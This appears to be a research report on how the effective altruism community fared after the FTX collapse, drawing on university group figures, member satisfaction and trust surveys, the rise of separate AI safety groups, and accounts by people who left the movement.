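One commenter asked about machine learning researchers, technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and academics at leading universities. EA groups particularly want to reach these people, who are more likely than most to have heard of EA. A survey of the whole population is weak evidence about them. Rethink Priorities surveyed educated and well-informed Americans in early 2023, but that is a much broader group. West had heard that FTX had especially alarmed people working in policy. He found this plausible, but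 suspected that they overestimated how much people outside EA cared.

### EA groups after 2022

CEA's accelerator program shrank from 63 groups in autumn 2022 to 26 the following spring, partly because CEA had started sending experienced organizers, perhaps a fifth of the autumn participants, to a separate mentoring program. It had also raised its admission standards because there was less money. In late 2023 it merged the two programs and stopped guaranteeing stipends to organizers of new groups. The table combines both programs from spring 2023 onward, and its 2023 group totals assume that no group took part in both.

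| Semester | Applications from organizers | Organizers accepted | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 (accelerator only) | No figure | 112 | 63 |
| Spring 2023 | 130 | 103 | 83 |
| Autumn 2023 | 147 | 111 | 81 |
| Spring 2024 | 123 | 98 | 63 |
| Autumn 2024 | 128 | 97 | 66 |

Applications rose in the year after FTX failed, so students evidently still wanted to run EA groups. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) reports that applications then fell by 13% between autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, after CEA stopped guaranteeing stipends. None of these figures measure how many students came to meetings.

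About 291 people completed introductory fellowships at Dutch university groups in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%, according to James Herbert of EA Netherlands. He was replying to *How Well Are University Groups Doing Post-FTX?* (Leong, 2024), which asked organizers whether they had noticed a decline. He had also heard from organizers that there was "far less interest" in EA programs but a lot in AI safety programs.

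The Dutch groups had grown very fast just before this. According to *Updates from the Dutch EA community*, the number of university groups rose from one to 13 during 2022, and completions of introductory programs of all kinds rose from 45 to about 400. Some decline after such a year would be unsurprising even without a scandal, and 2023 was still far above 2021. Leong thought that groups in Sydney had struggled largely because fewer students came to campus after the pandemic.

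Interest in AI safety was strong. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023) reports that 162 people had completed an AI safety course at a Dutch university: 48 in Delft, 40 in Groningen, 35 in Utrecht, 20 in Amsterdam and 19 in Tilburg. An online talk with researchers from OpenAI drew more than 1,500 people at four universities. The 162 is a running total, but if half of them finished in 2023, that would exceed the drop of 79 in EA fellowship completions that year. The Dutch figures are consistent both with students avoiding EA and with students becoming curious about AI after ChatGPT came out.

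In 2024, CEA began giving much more help to a few EA groups, starting with eight in the United States and two in Britain. Their organizers got a mentor over the summer and a retreat to plan the semester. CEA's Uni Groups Team dropped its general organizers' retreat and summer internship to make room for this work. According to Joris Pijpers of CEA, the pilot groups received an average of 32 fellowship applications each that autumn, up from 14 a year earlier, when two of the groups received none.

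The growth continued in 2025:

| People counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot groups: attended an introductory event | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Pilot groups: completed a fellowship | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Other supported groups: attended an introductory event | About 1,000 | About 1,500 | +50% |
| Other supported groups: completed a fellowship | About 650 | About 700 | +8% |

Intensive support clearly coincided with much larger groups, but the 2025 figures may cover more universities because CEA was planning to expand the pilot. The other groups are a better guide to ordinary demand, and their courses hardly grew. In both sets of groups, many more people came to an introductory event, but the number completing a fellowship grew much more slowly. The pilot groups had 55 fellowship graduates for every 100 event attendees in 2024 and 37 in 2025.

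All the groups that CEA supported produced roughly 760 fellowship graduates in 2024 and 935 in 2025. The 63 mostly new groups in the 2022 accelerator had produced almost 700. Established groups such as those at Harvard and Stanford, which CEA's later programs also supported, would have added to the 2022 total. EA groups as a whole therefore probably taught fewer students in 2024 than in 2022, and may not have fully recovered by 2025.

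### Did the groups push students toward AI?

Banerjee left EA in 2023 because he thought university groups persuaded students to prioritize AI before they could judge the arguments. At a retreat he attended in San Francisco, almost everyone had told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He went home agreeing with them, and took several months to decide that he had been "duped". He argued that newcomers at a retreat have no time to look up counterarguments and don't want to seem difficult.

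He then made a similar mistake as president. In the last session of one fellowship, he asked five students which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He pushed the two who had chosen AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. If organizers do this every semester, their group will fill up with people who worry about AI, even if the course changes nobody's mind.

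Banerjee suspected that he was exaggerating organizers' influence, because students who become deeply involved often already held similar views. By his account, a retreat he ran for newcomers from Columbia and three other universities didn't convince any of them to take EA seriously.

The replies were divided. One commenter thought two students out of five was weak evidence of groupthink. Another asked why someone should need a background in AI to worry about it, when nobody expects people who worry about climate change to be climate scientists. But a former organizer at another university had gone through almost the same thing, and felt sure they could get money from CEA by pretending to prioritize AI.

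Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with university groups, replied that her team shared many of these concerns. The team most often refused to support a group because the organizers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. Banerjee had also called his own pay "outrageous" and doubted that it made organizers work harder. McCurdy defended paying some students, because a stipend had let her run a group when she would otherwise have needed other part-time jobs. Another commenter worried that organizers who expected more money for promoting AI safety might gradually come to believe in it for that reason.

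MacAskill sympathized with Banerjee. He wrote that a group can easily count the AI safety researchers it has produced, but not the people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. His main suggestion was that AI safety should have its own movement, partly to keep it from "eating EA".

Banerjee didn't give FTX as a reason for leaving. His post and MacAskill's reply show that some people wanted to separate AI safety from EA to protect EA, regardless of how the scandal had affected its reputation.

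### AI safety groups get their own support

CEA admitted a few AI safety groups to its mentoring program in 2023. In 2024 it piloted a separate program for them, then spun it out as an independent organization called Kairos so that CEA could concentrate on groups based on EA's general principles. In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its own program for funding university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, having already passed EA groups to CEA. Open Philanthropy said it valued student groups as highly as before, but that organizers needed more active support than it could give. Students starting the two kinds of group now applied to different organizations for money and advice.

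Kairos's program for organizers grew quickly. Its first independent round, in 2024, accepted 35 people from 31 groups, while CEA's comparable program was mentoring 97 organizers in autumn 2024. By autumn 2025 Kairos's program had 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, and by summer 2026 it was supporting more than 100 a semester.

Funding grew even faster. In 2026, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, or about $25 million a year. This is more than the $21.8 million CEA spent on all its operations in 2025, though Kairos also runs research training and career workshops and plans to help start new organizations. Kairos had identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after its programs. It thinks it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these hires, but without a comparison group it is hard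 to know how many would have got such jobs anyway.

Demand also rose for reasons that had little to do with EA. Kairos's part-time research program, which isn't only for students, received 6,000 applications in one 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants mentioned recent AI news, including the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Many of the additional applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose. *AI safety university organizing*, which draws on conversations with organizers of more than ten leading groups, attributes the groups' rapid growth largely to deliberate advertising and good teaching.

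In July 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities and began looking for students to start more. It is hard to tell whether students now prefer EA or AI safety groups, because the available figures mostly count organizers and students can belong to both. But AI safety groups now have at least as much organized support as EA groups, and considerably more new funding.

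People still move between effective altruism and AI safety. In *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn*, Hazem thanked people at EA conferences for encouraging the University of Pennsylvania's AI safety group to start again in August 2026. Hazem had also tried and failed to find students to start EA groups at nearby Drexel, Haverford, Bryn Mawr and Swarthmore. Swarthmore was also on the Seeding Initiative's list of colleges without an AI safety group.

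## Satisfaction and trust as further scandals followed

University groups could replace lost members with new students each autumn, but people who were already in EA when FTX failed had another year of bad news. In early 2023 they read Bostrom's apology for his old email, and *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023) reported seven women's accounts of harassment and worse. The accusations against Nonlinear followed in September, and Bankman-Fried was convicted in early November. Two weeks later, OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some people blamed EA because some of the directors had ties to it.

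Rethink Priorities surveyed members again a few weeks later, from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, and ran its next full EA Survey a year after that.

### A smaller survey, a year on

In *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*, Moss (2023) presented the first of these as a supplement to the EA Survey. Rethink Priorities emailed the about 1,600 people who had taken the 2022 survey and agreed to further contact, and posted a link on the EA Forum. In total, 398 people answered, so at most about a quarter of those emailed replied. Moss noted that the emails often landed in spam folders.

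The 398 respondents were similar to the 2022 respondents in engagement and gender. Those who came by email were more satisfied than those who came from the Forum, where the post linking to this survey also advertised a separate one about sexual harassment.

Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 among people who answered the 2022 survey after the collapse. Among people Rethink Priorities could identify in both surveys, satisfaction fell by 0.41 points. This second comparison is better in principle, because a change in who answered can't affect it. But the group was small, so the true fall could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 0.86 points. Its members were also more satisfied than other respondents in both years.

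The anonymous analyst who had tracked EA's falling participation thought 6.77 was a poor score for a community people chose to join. Only about 12% of respondents gave a 9 or 10. The analyst estimated that satisfaction had fallen by 0.7 to 1.4 points since before FTX failed. The top of that range is hard to support. Respondents in December 2022 recalled a fall of 0.54 points, and adding either of the later falls brings the total to 0.76 or 0.95. Even these totals combine remembered ratings with ratings given at the time.

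### Had things got better or worse?

Respondents also rated how satisfied they remembered being shortly after the FTX collapse. The average was about 6.5, which was 0.27 points below their current satisfaction. So respondents believed their opinion of the community had improved, while the ratings they had given in 2022 suggest it had worsened.

Rethink Priorities considered two explanations. Members may have misremembered, in which case their satisfaction kept falling and they didn't notice. Or they may have understood "shortly after the FTX collapse" to include the following months, when they learned more about what had happened. In that case, satisfaction fell further in early 2023, then partly recovered by December.

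Respondents whom the researchers could identify in both surveys had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 in 2022. A fall of 0.41 would put them at about 7.0 a year later, and they remembered having been at 6.9. Since memories tend to drift toward present opinion, ordinary forgetting could explain most of their error. It can't explain why respondents as a whole remembered being less satisfied than they were now, because drift toward present opinion should not go past it. Either there was a worse period in between, or people assumed that they must have felt terrible after such a scandal.

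Satisfaction may have reached its low point later, since *TIME* reported the warnings about Bankman-Fried in March 2023, but nobody surveyed members that spring. Even if satisfaction then recovered, it was still lower at the end of 2023 than in the first weeks after FTX failed.

### Reasons for being unhappy

The researchers invited all 398 respondents to write down reasons for dissatisfaction and say how important each was. The 304 who did so were more than a point less satisfied than the others, so their answers describe the unhappier part of the sample.

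No single complaint dominated. Of the 304 respondents, 22% named EA's choice of causes as a very important reason, 20% its leaders, 19% problems with diversity and inclusion, 18% scandals, and 16% too much focus on AI, threats to humanity's survival or longtermism. When the researchers counted reasons of any importance, diversity and inclusion came up most often, in 38% of answers.

FTX was a very important reason for 13%, or about 40 people. About 4% named the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman, 3% scandals involving harassment, 1% Nonlinear, and fewer than 1% Wytham Abbey. Rethink Priorities suspected that recent events were fresher in people's minds. That makes FTX's lead more striking, because FTX's collapse was a year old and the OpenAI dispute only weeks old.

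These percentages don't show how much FTX contributed to the fall in satisfaction. Members had complained for years about elitism, diversity and the choice of causes. As the anonymous analyst pointed out, it isn't obvious why such old problems should have made people less satisfied in 2023 than in 2022.

Moss suggested that many members used to assume EA's main organizations knew what they were doing, and that the FTX crisis may have damaged that faith and made them more receptive to other criticisms. If so, someone who began to doubt EA because of FTX could truthfully write a year later that their main complaint was its choice of causes. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can when FTX failed, also thought that several problems had compounded one another. In his view, hostility to some of EA's more unusual ideas was already growing before the publicity for MacAskill's book, and FTX then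 collapsed while the movement was getting a lot of attention. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers didn't ask respondents what had changed their minds.

Members who complained about AI wanted EA to do less work on it. Most other complaints about causes were that EA neglected animals or global health and development. These members had a reason, independent of any scandal, to want AI safety to become more separate from EA.

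Highly engaged members were more likely than others to mention leaders and scandals, the top two complaints among the most engaged. Their satisfaction had also fallen the most. After the collapse in 2022, they were clearly more satisfied with EA than less engaged members, but most of that gap had disappeared by the end of 2023. It had returned by the 2024 EA Survey, in which highly engaged people's satisfaction averaged 7.33 and everyone else's averaged 6.83. Perhaps satisfaction among highly engaged members fell for a year and then recovered. The unhappiest of them may also have left, or the smaller sample may have been misleading.

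### Trust in organizations and leaders

Most respondents still trusted CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, but they trusted CEA much less than the other two. Its average rating was 0.88 standard deviations below that of 80,000 Hours and 0.81 below that of Open Philanthropy. If trust followed a bell curve, the average rating of CEA would be lower than about four-fifths of the ratings of 80,000 Hours.

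Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly since December 2022. The fall for 80,000 Hours was small enough to be due to chance. Too few people had answered the trust questions both times to compare the same people's answers, so some of the change may come from different people answering.

In the same survey, 41% of respondents agreed that "EA currently has a vacuum of leadership" (30% somewhat and 11% strongly), while 22% disagreed. The most common single answer was neither agreeing nor disagreeing. The result is plausible, since EA's best-known figures had said little about FTX over the previous year and CEA had been under interim management.

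Moss didn't put much weight on this result because he worried that the statement was leading, and that generally unhappy people would agree with it whether or not a lack of leadership bothered them. The written complaints support his caution. Rethink Priorities' category for complaints about leadership included criticism of particular leaders, poor decisions, a lack of accountability and the centralization of power. People who think a few individuals have too much power over EA may not want stronger leaders.

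Forty-six percent of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26% disagreed. In December 2022, 39% had wanted it to look "very different", but that is a stronger demand, so the two figures don't show that the desire for reform had grown.

### Fewer people say "EA"

Thirty-nine percent of respondents had become less engaged in EA over the past year, 29% had become more engaged, and 31% reported no change. The balance may have been better across the whole movement, because the survey mostly went to people who had answered a year earlier and had few ways of reaching newcomers, whose engagement is most likely to be rising. But people who had left entirely were unlikely to answer, which could make the balance look better than it was.

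Respondents also said which of these changes they had made:

| Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
| Stopped using online EA spaces | 6.8% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA ideas or projects | 6.3% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 5.5% |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4.3% |
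| Stopped donating to EA projects | 2.5% |

About 120 of the 398 had stopped using the name, while about 10 had stopped donating. A year earlier, 38% of members had said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. The questions differ, but many people had evidently remained reluctant, and this had affected what they said to others.

Moss found that most of the other changes were common only among people who rated their satisfaction below the midpoint of the scale, but people at every level of satisfaction had stopped saying "EA". Those who had stopped were somewhat less likely to have made most of the other changes, so dropping the name probably wasn't the first step toward leaving for most of them.

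Moss thought some members who fully supported EA had decided it was unwise to promote it by name while the press was so critical. He added that the name itself might be tarnished, but that avoiding it has a drawback. If one friend recommends a talk on "high impact careers" and another a book on "existential security", a newcomer may never learn that one movement connects them. He wanted to test EA's name against alternatives before anyone concluded that dropping it was a good idea.

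Another commenter, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, expected the silence to be temporary. He compared it to the crypto market, where enthusiasts stop talking when prices crash and start again once prices recover. That could describe the 15% who had temporarily stopped promoting EA, though the survey didn't establish how many of them had resumed.

The survey also doesn't show why each person stopped using the name, and some reasons may have been unrelated to FTX. For example, someone who had moved into AI policy might have found "AI safety" a better description of their work.

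### The 2024 EA Survey

*Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone involved with EA, "however loosely", to answer the next full survey. That survey almost didn't happen. Rethink Priorities' appeal for donations, *2024 version of the EA Survey*, explained that the EA Infrastructure Fund had covered half the cost but wanted others to contribute.

Satisfaction averaged 7.11, with 47% of respondents giving a score of 8 or higher. The average was 7.16 for the whole 2022 survey and 7.26 in 2020. The decline since 2020 was small, at 0.15 points. Rethink Priorities described it as not statistically significant, but its published margins of error suggest that the decline is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

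New members were the most satisfied with EA. People who had joined in 2024 gave an average rating of 7.55, compared with 6.25 among those involved since before 2010, whose ratings also varied more. FTX can't fully explain this gap, because long-standing members tended to be less satisfied even before the collapse. If dissatisfied people steadily left and nothing else changed, the longest-standing members should be more satisfied than newer ones. Since they are the least satisfied, people may become less satisfied with EA over time, or the early members may have been less satisfied from the start.

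Respondents who gave higher priority to AI risk or to building the EA movement tended to be more satisfied. For global poverty and health, satisfaction was highest among people who gave it middling priority and lower among its strongest supporters. The 2022 survey had shown a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.25 between satisfaction and favoring longtermist causes over neartermist ones. That correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction, so many people don't fit the pattern.

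Two years after FTX, people who thought AI risk was especially important were still among the more satisfied members of EA, much as in December 2022. This may partly be because dissatisfied people in this group were more likely to stop answering EA surveys. A disillusioned AI safety researcher could leave EA, keep the same job and still attend AI safety events. Someone working on a cause without such a large community of its own might have found it harder to leave EA and keep their friends and colleagues.

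The survey included two new questions about sharing EA with others. Seventy percent of respondents were comfortable bringing a friend to EA spaces, but only 53% were comfortable telling people about their own involvement. Some of that gap may come from the answer scales, which had seven points for the first question and five for the second. Still, almost half of respondents chose the midpoint or lower on the second question, even though the group was fairly satisfied.

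### Five scores that don't form a line

| Survey | Average satisfaction | Difficulty in comparing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 EA Survey | 7.26 | Two years before the collapse |
| 2022 EA Survey, everyone | 7.16 | Combines answers from before and after the collapse |
| 2022 EA Survey, after 7 November | 6.99 | Less engaged people tend to answer later |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 | Small sample, recruited mainly by email |
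| 2024 EA Survey | 7.11 | About 42% fewer respondents than in 2022 |

In the full surveys alone, satisfaction declined gently from 7.26 to 7.16 to 7.11. The last three rows instead show a fall to 6.77, followed by a recovery of a third of a point within a year. The data support both readings because each row describes a different mix of people.

The apparent recovery in 2024 is especially doubtful. The smaller survey reached few newcomers, who are the most satisfied members, so a full survey run at the same time would probably have produced a higher average. But people who agree to receive more surveys are probably also more satisfied than average, which would have raised the smaller survey's score. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

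The number of EA Survey respondents fell from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024. This could mean that many people had left EA, but the survey was also open for less time in 2024. The 2022 survey opened on 30 October (Moss and Sleegers, 2022, *Announcing EA Survey 2022*) and was still open in December. The 2024 survey opened on 9 December and was due to close on 31 December.

### How departures can hide a fall

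A community's average satisfaction can rise when its less satisfied members leave, even if no one becomes happier. EA's average in 2020 was 7.26, which is a total of 726 points for every 100 members. If ten of those 100 left, and their average was 4, the total would fall by 40 to 686. The average among the remaining 90 would be about 7.6, more than a third of a point higher than before.

Now suppose that each of the remaining members becomes half a point less satisfied. The average falls to about 7.1, almost exactly the score in the 2024 EA Survey. That score could therefore result either from a tenth of the members leaving and the rest becoming noticeably less satisfied, or from hardly anyone leaving and satisfaction falling very slightly.

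The anonymous analyst checked the follow-up survey for signs that some people had stopped responding. Compared with late 2022, fewer respondents gave scores of 9 or 10 and more gave scores from 3 to 5, but there was no increase in scores of 1 or 2. The analyst reasoned that if the whole community had become less satisfied, some people should have moved into the lowest scores too, and concluded that the unhappiest members had probably stopped answering. Moss liked the idea but thought the sample was too small, because hardly anyone had chosen those scores in either survey. His caution was justified, since 1% of the 398 respondents is only about four people.

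The full surveys allow a better check, because Rethink Priorities can identify many people who answered more than once. A commenter had suggested that left-wing members were leaving because of the scandals, since their share of respondents had fallen. Moss looked for the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data. His figures add up to about 3,200 people, about 77% of whom didn't reappear. The share who didn't reappear was similar on the left (77%), the center-left (73%) and the center (74%). It was higher on the right, but very few respondents were right-wing. Some of the fall in left-wing respondents came from people changing how they described themselves, as 27% of those on the left whom Moss could follow had moved to the center-left.

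Most of the missing 77% may still have been in EA. They could have been busy, missed the announcement or used another email address. In the 2022 survey, 84% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, as did 86% in 2024. But these predictions come only from people who hadn't already left, and the missing group is so large that a tenth of the movement, or several times that, could have left without the survey showing it.

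### Nothing newer than 2024

Early in 2025, Rethink Priorities planned to run another interim survey that year and a full one in 2026. By June 2026, Moss's list of posts had no results from either. The newest satisfaction figures, published on 29 October 2025, were from the 2024 survey, which Moss still cited in later comments.

Rethink Wellbeing's 2026 survey covered members' mental health and productivity, not their satisfaction with the community. CEA reported that its largest EA Global conference, in 2025, received the highest satisfaction score in four years, but that score came from people who had applied to attend and were rating the event. No published survey of satisfaction with the community has yet included the many people who joined CEA's programs during the growth of 2025.

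## Accounts by people who left

Surveys of members miss people who have stopped answering them, but some of those people have explained why they left in essays, interviews and forum posts. Their accounts can show how someone came to leave, but not how many others left for the same reason, because few people publish an explanation. Before FTX failed, Helen (2022) wrote in *Leaning into EA disillusionment* that people who become disillusioned after giving years to EA usually fade away quietly, because by then they doubt that the movement can correct its mistakes and would rather work out what to do next than write a careful critique.

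### Turnover before 2022

Members were leaving, or thinking about it, long before the scandals. *My coming of age as an EA*, an account of growing skeptical of the movement, dates from around the end of 2015. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, gathered several estimates of how many people left or cut back:

| Group | Period | Left or cut back |
|---|---|---|
| 24 speakers at a CEA retreat in 2014 | 6 years | 4% |
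| All 69 people on that retreat's list | 6 years | 14% |
| Giving What We Can members | 5 years | 23% |
| About 1,500 people who took the 2014 EA Survey | 4 years | 40% |
| 22 acquaintances of one member, giving about 10% of their income | 5 years | 64% |

The rates vary so much mainly because some groups were far more involved than others. The figure for Giving What We Can was a rough guess from 2014 and was probably too low, since its later evaluation found that many pledgers had stopped recording donations. Overall, Todd estimated that about 20% of the 2,000 most engaged members would become less involved over five years, or 4.4% a year. In 2021 CEA checked on 129 people from EA organizations who had attended a virtual conference the year before. About six of them (4.7%) seemed to have left.

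At Todd's rate, almost 90 of those 2,000 people would pull back every year without any scandal, and about 330 would have done so in the four years after FTX failed. Even dozens of farewell posts would therefore be weak evidence of an unusual exodus. However, Todd warned that EA had not yet been through a major scandal, so past rates might underestimate future ones. A change would also be hard to detect, since CEA calculated that it would need a sample of 185 people to notice if annual departures doubled from 5% to 10%.

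Of the people who responded to the 2022 EA Survey, 77% didn't reappear in the 2024 data. Before FTX failed, an attempt to match respondents by email address had found that about 73% didn't reappear in another year's survey. The methods and the gaps between surveys may differ, but it was apparently normal to lose track of about three-quarters of respondents.

### Leaving the ideas, the community or the name

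People can stop believing in EA's ideas, stop taking part in its community, or only stop using its name. Todd counted people as dropouts only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing the kinds of work it considers high-impact. By that definition, an AI safety researcher who cut off all contact with EA would not count as a dropout.

Most of the accounts below are by people who left or moved away from the community but kept many of its ideas. Sempere (2024), in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, compares this to wanting to reform American finance after 2008 but finding Occupy Wall Street deeply disappointing. *How democratic is effective altruism really* is by someone who used to be closely involved and still thinks many of EA's ideas are worth defending. Fewer of these writers reject the ideas completely, perhaps because people who no longer care about the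 ideas have little reason to write about EA.

### Leaders who didn't listen

People who explained their disillusionment at length mostly gave reasons other than FTX, though many members had reason to feel betrayed by it. Carey guessed that between 200 and 800 members had lost jobs, savings or reputation. In *Evan Gaensbauer's shortform*, Gaensbauer described crying after learning, for the fifth or sixth time, that close friends in EA had lost everything.

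Sempere criticized Open Philanthropy, the funder that survived. He argued that a global health charity can prove itself with estimates of how much good it does per dollar, but nobody can reliably show that one AI safety research agenda is better than another, so funding for AI safety depends on grantmakers' personal judgment. He estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied about 90% of the movement's money, so ambitious members had to compete for the attention of a few overworked people. Some moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to socialize with them.

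Sempere had disagreed with Open Philanthropy about its strategy and hadn't felt heard. He also thought leaders were hypocritical about risk, because they expected an ordinary member with a risky plan to build consensus first, while Open Philanthropy could give $30 million to OpenAI. He called this "leadership without consent". He would have been more willing to follow extraordinarily competent leaders, but he didn't think these leaders were that competent. He advised people to take EA money sometimes, keep the ability to leave comfortably, and "walk away more often".

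The 90% figure is a guess based on 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave about $450 million and Jaan Tallinn gave $23 million. The FTX Future Fund briefly offered a large alternative in 2022, so its collapse probably made members more dependent on Open Philanthropy again, though Sempere doesn't blame the scandal for this problem. Accounts like his can also contain errors. An earlier version of his essay hinted that an Open Philanthropy grantmaker got a seat on Anthropic's board because of Moskovitz's investment in the company, and Sempere corrected this after the grantmaker objected.

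### What happened to critics

Carla Zoe Cremer's disillusionment began years before FTX failed. According to *The good delusion* (2022), the German magazine *Stern* introduced its readers to EA in 2017 with an article about her, then 22. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer says she always refused to call herself an effective altruist but was enthusiastic for a few months.

In 2018, a senior member suggested that she trade cryptocurrency to raise money for the movement. She flew to Oxford to meet Bankman-Fried, who had recently founded Alameda. Her trial day was badly organized, nobody on his team seemed interested in who she was, and she had given up on the job halfway through. The next year, someone leaked her the draft of a system that CEA was considering for scoring people at its conferences. It took points off for an average IQ and gave low scores to people working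 on global poverty and high scores to those working on AI or at EA organizations. The person behind the draft told her that CEA had dropped the idea and agreed that members should know about it, but she says nobody ever told them.

In 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a paper arguing that a wider range of people should help decide which risks to humanity are worth taking. Some EA researchers urged them not to publish it, fearing that donors would stop funding the institutions where the two worked. They lost "friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the dispute, according to a passage quoted in *How democratic is effective altruism really*. In February 2022, Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office proposing incentives for whistleblowers, reports on conflicts of interest and democratic control of some grants. By her account, EA adopted none of her suggestions.

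EA's leaders did respond to criticism. MacAskill publicly told Cremer he was sorry about her experience and offered to fund critical research. In 2022, a contest for criticism of EA awarded $120,000 to 31 of its 341 entries. But neither response changed who made the decisions, which was Cremer's main concern. When Griffes (2023) shared Cremer's essay on the EA Forum, one commenter found many of her concerns legitimate, disliked a few "potshots", and hoped she wouldn't give up on the community.

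Cremer believes her proposals would probably have reduced EA's exposure to Bankman-Fried. This is plausible for the whistleblower incentives, since several people reportedly had concerns about him as early as 2018. It is less clear for democratic grantmaking, because most members would probably have voted to accept his money in early 2022.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a science writer who had received grants from EA organizations and worked for them, left in 2024 after a similar experience. For more than a year she had published criticism of EA's honesty. She complained, among other things, that some vegan advocates denied that a vegan diet could have any health drawbacks, and that other members let them. Many people complimented her posts, but according to her project's page on the funding site Manifund, there was "no concrete evidence of change she cares about". She came to believe that she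 had done harm by spreading EA. One commenter on Telleen-Lawton (2024), *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*, thought a few false claims on Facebook were a poor reason to judge a whole movement. Another replied that people should care most about honesty in their own movement, and that FTX had shown the danger of letting the ends justify the means.

### Doubts about the philosophy and the turn to AI

Some people left because they disagreed with where EA's reasoning had led. *Why I’m leaving* is by a member who had joined because EA used reason and science to help others efficiently. Over several years, the member saw EA's attention shift from concrete projects to existential risks, and then to research on how possible future technologies might affect hypothetical beings.

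The member objected to using expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, to favor tiny chances of huge benefits. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives, so by this measure it beats a project certain to save 9,000. The member understood the argument, but thought that a movement that kept accepting smaller probabilities in exchange for larger benefits would lose "its soul". The member left the Forum and gave up the EA label, but planned to keep donating to projects with concrete goals.

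One reader strongly downvoted the post for repeating common opinions without evidence. A community builder replied that they had often heard the same things from several people, and that many were already leaving. This suggests that others shared the member's views, though a community builder probably hears from unhappy members more than most people do.

In 2025, another long-standing member wrote on the EA Forum that "my heart isn't in it anymore". Their student group, from about 2015 to 2017, had put global poverty first, animal welfare second and AI a distant third. By 2025, EA seemed to them to be mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. They thought AGI was extremely unlikely before 2030 and concluded that EA was staking its credibility on a mistake. They still wanted to give to cost-effective charities, but no longer wanted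 to discuss them with the EA community.

The same member wrote separately that EA's shift toward AI had nothing to do with FTX, but listed sexual harassment, racism and the way people had defended Nonlinear among the reasons for leaving. Someone replied that what people in EA talked about had changed more than what they funded, and that EA might be spending as much on poverty and animals as before. Even so, the member had lost the group of friends who used to talk about those causes.

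### Burnout and lost identity

Helen describes disillusionment in three phases, which are infatuation, doubt and distancing. At first, a person is thrilled to find others who care about the same things. They assume these people have worked everything out, so they change careers, make EA friends and defer to the community's views. Later they meet some of its leaders and find them less reliable than expected, or discover that an apparent consensus is based on very little. By then, admitting that EA might be wrong could mean losing their job, friends and sense of purpose. One of Helen's friends felt unable to think independently about some of these questions. Finally, the person accepts that EA can't give them what they hoped for, and often leaves.

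The more someone has rearranged their life around EA, the more painful the later phases are. In mathbabe's *An interview with someone who left effective altruism* (2024), a former student organizer at St Andrews recalls being "totally diehard" at first. Helen advises keeping friends and interests outside EA, both for support and because it is easier to question a community when your whole life doesn't depend on it.

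Helen wrote this before FTX failed, so people can become disillusioned without a scandal. But a scandal could make many infatuated people doubt EA at the same time. One commenter cautioned that EA isn't always to blame. They had joined social justice groups, then EA, then academic economics, each with demands that seemed endless, and had come to see their disillusionment as partly a personal problem.

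### Where AI safety workers fall

In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Matt Reardon describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to identify as effective altruists and now see themselves only as working on AI safety. He says they believe EA showed them the right problem but has nothing more to offer them. Their reason for leaving is nearly the opposite of that of the member who found EA too focused on AI.

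One AI safety researcher now identifies as "EA-adjacent", a term for people who share much of EA's outlook or network but decline the label. The researcher cited philosophical disagreements, denied that FTX or public relations played any part, and was still grateful to EA donors for funding the research. Some people working in AI policy have a more practical reason to drop the name. Carey warned soon after FTX failed that a link to EA could harm policy careers.

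### People who stayed

Helen, who works on AI policy, called herself "quasi-disillusioned". She agreed with many of her disillusioned friends' criticisms but stayed involved in EA, though at a greater distance than before. She thought this was partly because she had gone through the three phases early and fairly quickly.

Timothy Telleen-Lawton, a member since 2013, recorded a conversation with Van Nostrand in which each tried to change the other's mind about EA. He said he would also have left if he had been through what she had, but he thought EA was ready for a renaissance. He decided to test this by challenging EA to meet his standards of integrity, and they agreed that he should leave if he lost hope that it would. A commenter on their conversation had also thought about quitting, and had stopped organizing an EA group in 2023 because they were no longer confident about helping the movement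 grow. They still took part because of its good qualities.

In *There and back again*, LotteG (2024) describes discovering EA as a first-year student in 2016, leaving, and later returning. A count of members who leave in a single year would miss returns like this one.

Some critics have tried to rebuild the community. Reardon started a project to revive in-person EA groups. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, May 2026) argued that EA had become more ideological and less interested in truth, and that CEA's pursuit of growth was taking EA in the wrong direction. Hbesceli still wanted someone to look after the movement, with that work organized around EA's core principles.

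## Building community around principles or around AI safety

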